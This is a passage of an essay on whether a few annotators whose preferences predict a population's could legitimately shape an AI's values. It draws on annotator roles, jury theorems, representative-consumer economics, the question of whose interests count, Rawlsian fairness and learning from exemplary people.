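| 1 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
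| 300 | 0.9 | 12.0 |

Two people picked at random would typically miss by 10.6 points, which is better than any number of volunteers could do. If real models followed this pattern, developers should spend money on finding the right people before hiring more. If models trained on volunteers did as well as those trained on randomly picked people, selection would matter less than survey researchers expect.

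Predicting the strangers' choices would not be enough, since P3L's robots could behave poorly even when the predictions were good. The strangers should also compare the models' answers without knowing which group trained each model. They should see answers that express different values, or the models' tendency to answer alike would hide the differences between groups. Some strangers should answer the same questions twice, to show how much of the remaining error comes from their own inconsistency.

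The researchers could test constitutions in the same way, by asking separate groups of *k* people to write one and training a model on each. For models trained on either ratings or principles, they should report how well the models serve both minorities and the average stranger. They should also report everyday requests separately from moral conflicts, because three people might be enough for summaries and travel advice, while 300 might be too few for questions about religion or the end of life.

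## Whether predicting a population gives a right to speak for it

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found three people whose preferences perfectly predicted everyone else's, on religion and the end of life as well as travel advice. Would it then be right for an AI to consult only those three?

Someone can predict other people without agreeing with them. If a woman always votes for the loser in two-candidate elections, her vote predicts every result, but nobody would let her choose the winner. An AI could use the three people's answers to work out what everyone else wants, and act on that. If it instead did whatever the three wanted, they would have power over everybody else and would need some right to it.

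### Three jobs for an annotator

Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make clear what annotators' judgements are for. Annotators might extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence, or exercise authority. How many annotators a developer needs, and which ones, depends on which of these roles they have.

Annotators who extend the designers' judgement answer as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time for. One annotator is enough if she can imitate the designers perfectly. If each annotator matches the designers 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer of three annotators will match 84% of the time. The annotators don't need to resemble the public, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike.

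Annotators can also provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. The developer should then ask people who know. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group can make up for modest knowledge. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right 98% of the time. About 65 such people would match one pharmacist who is right 95% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 will be right just 2% of the time. Three people who predicted the public perfectly would predict its mistakes too. The people who suffer a harm are sometimes best able to recognise it, so Coyne recommends a diverse group for judging harm, even if its members don't match the population's proportions.

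A random sample is enough to learn a community's own views, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, and one unusually perceptive person might be enough too. The three perfect predictors would also be enough, provided the developer used them to work out how opinion divides and not only which side has the majority.

When people have authority, the developer has a reason to do what they decide because of who they are, even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority. He argues that a random or representative group could serve as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. He sets no minimum size, but three people would be a poor legislature. The majority vote of three people picked at random would match the view of a 60% majority of the public only 65% of the time. There would also be only a 6%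 chance that the three included anyone from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and raising that chance to 95% would take 149 people.

Even if a few people's answers perfectly predicted a population's preferences, those people would lack the authority to speak for it. The developer would have chosen them because their answers fitted a formula, without giving anyone else a chance to serve, and no one could vote them out.

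Coyne assigns different questions to different roles, which gives different answers about the three:

| Question for the developer | Role Coyne recommends | Would three perfect predictors be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Should the AI sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement | Only if they share the designers' taste |
| Is its advice on a medicine's dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | No, unless they know about medicines |
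| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's views | Yes |
| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | No |

The last row is debatable. The election had a winner, and a critic could object that no legislature, however representative, should decide whether an AI tells people who won. Coyne answers that refusing to discuss a political controversy raises a question of democratic legitimacy, even when the controversy is about a fact.

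He also defends leaving some decisions to the designers. A company has an interest in how its product responds, and if its own staff decide, everyone knows whom to blame for harm. But a company that screens annotators for agreement with its staff can't also claim that the annotators speak for the public. If it makes that claim, it may appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control.

Annotators also mix these roles when their instructions are vague. Asked only whether an answer is "harmful", one annotator may apply company policy, another may guess what most people think, and a third may follow her own conscience. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare annotators to judges, who must apply abstract principles that sometimes conflict. They argue that developers leave annotators too much unexamined discretion, and propose measuring which principles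 annotators put first. The discretion of a mini-legislature's members would need the same scrutiny.

Some people doubt that annotators could have authority over the company that hires them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise government itself, and that a company could bind itself in a similar way.

### A stand-in that everyone disagrees with

Economists have long faced a version of this problem, because many of their models replace millions of shoppers with one imaginary "representative consumer". In the "positive" sense, this consumer only has to buy what the whole group would buy. In the stronger, "normative" sense, the consumer's satisfaction must also measure how well the group is doing, according to some rule for weighing one person's welfare against another's.

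Antonelli in 1886 and Gorman in 1953 worked out when a group's purchases depend only on its total wealth and not on who has it. At any given prices, everyone must divide an extra pound among goods in the same way. If Ruth would spend £7 of an extra £10 on books and Tom would spend £2, moving £10 from Ruth to Tom cuts book sales by £5, so no single shopper with the group's total wealth could predict them. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, writes the condition as

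*vᵢ*(*p*, *wᵢ*) = *aᵢ*(*p*) + *b*(*p*) × *wᵢ*

Here *vᵢ* is the most satisfaction that person *i* can get with wealth *wᵢ* at prices *p*. *aᵢ* can differ between people, but *b*, the satisfaction from an extra pound, must be the same for everyone. Adding up these equations gives a representative consumer whose choices predict the group's purchases and whose satisfaction equals the sum of everyone's.

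Real populations don't meet this condition, so economists often assume a fixed rule for dividing income, such as equal shares, which gives many more groups a representative consumer. But Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, warns that a representative who makes exactly the group's choices may still prefer one situation to another when every member of the group prefers the second. Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984, and Dow and Werlang gave a larger one in 1988.

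Jerison's *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) gives a more extreme example, with two people who have equal incomes. When the price of one good doubles, each of them needs 75% more income to be as well off as before. The representative consumer, who always buys the average of what the two would buy, needs only 12% more. If the price doubled and incomes rose by 50%, the representative consumer would welcome the change even though both people would be worse off.

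The gap comes from how economists calculate what the representative needs. They raise the price in tiny steps, each time adding enough income to cover the extra cost of what the group is buying. On the way to 75%, one of the two people needs help slightly sooner than the other, so equal top-ups soon leave that person short. In this example, people who fall short buy much less of the more expensive good. This makes the next top-up smaller, and soon both people are short.

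Jerison doesn't conclude that economists should abandon representative consumers. The example depends on a good that people buy more of when its price rises, which economists seldom observe. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would make the representative agree with the real people. In two examples based on a standard model of economic growth, the gap stayed below 3.4%.

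Dow and Werlang proved that a representative's preferences measure some version of the group's welfare if and only if they never conflict with a preference that everyone in the group shares. Researchers with data on individuals could check this condition. But meeting it shows only that the representative's preferences fit *some* way of weighing people's welfare, which someone who would give more weight to the poor could still reject.

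If everyone objected, an AI that could predict each person separately would detect it. The danger arises when a developer knows only a crowd's aggregate choices and treats the model that reproduces them as a person whose wishes count.

Kirman also points out that a representative can stop being representative when policy changes. In one of his examples, new limits on borrowing to buy shares affect only some investors, so a representative fitted to the old market predicts the result wrongly. The three perfect predictors could fail in the same way. If an AI transformed half the public's jobs but not theirs, their answers might stop matching other people's. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that follows them, and three people would be much easier to manipulate than a society.

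### Who counts as everyone

The claim that three people predict "everyone" also assumes that the developer has decided who everyone is. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers who want an AI to follow society's views must still decide for themselves whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation).

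A self-driving car might learn how to drive from its passengers, who may like to go fast, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. Even if three passengers' preferences perfectly predicted those of all other passengers, the car would still ignore most of the people it affects. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that future generations may vastly outnumber the living. He also asks whether animals should have standing, since robots that learned only from farm managers could make factory farming crueller.

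How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns to predict her driving will speed, but one that learns to predict her questionnaire answers will save energy, even if both predictions are perfect. In 41 studies of how much people discount the future, the rates ranged from −6%, which values future gains above present ones, to infinity, which gives future gains no value. Part of that spread comes from what the studies covered, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how they measured preferences. The method of aggregation matters too, because different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

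An AI can't settle these matters by asking people, because someone must first decide whom to ask. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum concludes that following society's views is less neutral than it looks, and that this makes it more reasonable for designers to choose an ethical view themselves, such as maximising the welfare of all sentient beings.

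Designers can't avoid every ethical choice, but some choices give them much more power than others. A designer who gives every adult an equal vote decides far less than one who settles every question alone, and the public can see the rule and object to it. Choosing an ethical view in advance doesn't avoid the problem of standing (whose interests count) either, as Baum accepts. For example, a designer who maximises welfare still has to decide whether to include the welfare of fish.

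Prediction has its best claim to speak for those who can't be surveyed, such as animals and people not yet born. If they have standing at all, somebody has to judge on their behalf, and a few careful people may do that better than a random sample.

### Fair principles and negotiated standards

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, would object to building three people's morality into everyone's AI even if those three knew what is right, and not only what others want. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, however good the arguments. Since the designers couldn't persuade everyone, they would be imposing their values, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons.

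Human rights are a promising candidate. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, leave most of an AI's choices open. Rights to health care or education would guide it further, but fewer people accept them. Published codes of AI ethics also agree less than they seem to. A 2019 review of 84 documents found them converging on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differing over what these meant. Companies had produced the largest share, and Africa and South America were underrepresented.

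Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. Rawls noted in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we can view this choice as that of one person picked at random, because everyone behind the veil would find the same arguments convincing. One person could therefore choose for everybody in principle, but real people cannot forget who they are. A rich atheist may guess wrongly what she would want as a poor believer, so developers would need other people to correct their guesses.

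Critics can reply that Gabriel imposes a value too. He starts from the idea that people are free and equal, and someone who thinks scripture should govern public life may not accept the principles that follow. Such a person would still have to give something up under his approach, though less than under a rival's complete morality.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as driver or assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. Preferences would serve only as evidence about those standards. For example, three people might predict perfectly that most users would enjoy an AI that could produce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could still have a fair claim to a veto. A standard for advisers could likewise protect Tom from the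 harsh comments Ruth wants to send him, even if most users would want to send them.

People may not agree on what standards an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can use its own standards where the AI hardly affects outsiders. Where it does affect them, people still have strong reasons to agree on minimum standards of safety. They also suggest that an AI could follow standards that people *would* agree to, which could fill gaps in real agreements and avoid much negotiation.

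Even if three people's answers showed exactly what everyone would accept, there would still be a reason to negotiate. Tom may know for certain that Ruth would lend him her car, but he should still ask, because the car is hers. Asking leaves her free to refuse or to set a condition. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient according to a prediction of what she would want, but has to ask once the patient wakes up. An AI that makes millions of small decisions a day can't consult everybody about each one, so it will often have to rely on predictions, as the doctor does while the patient is unconscious. A developer has less excuse for never asking people about the general rules.

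### Learning from exemplary people

A developer might also choose a few people because they are good, whether or not they are typical. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people can find out what goodness is by studying those they admire on reflection. They can pick out these people without first knowing what goodness is, just as people could point to water and talk about it long before anyone knew its chemical formula. Some researchers in machine ethics have similarly tried to build agents "whose behavior emulates morally praiseworthy human behavior", according to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others that Baum quotes.

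There are good reasons to teach an AI values from a few well-chosen people rather than a random sample of the public. People learn the violin from someone who plays it well. Tact and courage are hard to write down as rules but may be easier to copy from someone who has them. In a society that accepted slavery, a few abolitionists would have taught an AI better values than a cross-section of the population. Baum adds that much of the best moral philosophy came from people who worked largely alone.

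But admiration can be badly wrong. Zagzebski's example of a saint was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. People watched and admired him for decades, but in 2020, the year after he died, an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had engaged in manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women.

Careful thinkers can also reach conclusions that hardly anyone shares. Baum's example is David Benatar, who concluded that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Yudkowsky's objection to starting from the wisest people applies here too, since somebody has to decide what counts as wise.

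Exemplarists can answer that learning from someone doesn't mean obeying her. An AI could copy the way a wise woman listens and tells people hard truths, and still leave decisions to the people they affect. Gabriel objects to imposing values, and this would impose much less. A developer could also ask a random sample of the public to nominate the exemplars, so that the public would choose the AI's teachers without having to be good teachers itself.

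### What data could settle

Researchers could test whether a few people's preferences still predict everyone's after an AI has changed people's lives. They could also give people in many countries the same concrete cases, to see whether those who endorse "fairness" reach the same verdicts.

The case for exemplars would be harder to test. Researchers could add a group of admired people to the training experiment and see whether the public prefers the model trained on them to one trained on a random group. Both sides could accept the result if the public preferred the exemplars' model. If it preferred the other, an exemplarist could reply that the public had failed to recognise wisdom, and more data of the same kind would not refute that reply.

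An experiment could also measure how much people mind being predicted. Researchers could tell half the participants that a rule for an AI was chosen by vote, and the other half that the same rule was chosen by predicting how they would vote. If the second group accepted the rule less readily, people would evidently care about being asked as well as about the result.

The three perfect predictors could answer that question too, since their answers predict what everyone thinks about being consulted. If most people want developers to ask them, an AI relying on the three would learn that it should consult everybody else. If 90% don't mind being left out, predicting what people want won't settle whether that 90% can give up the other 10%'s claim to be asked, so someone still has to decide.
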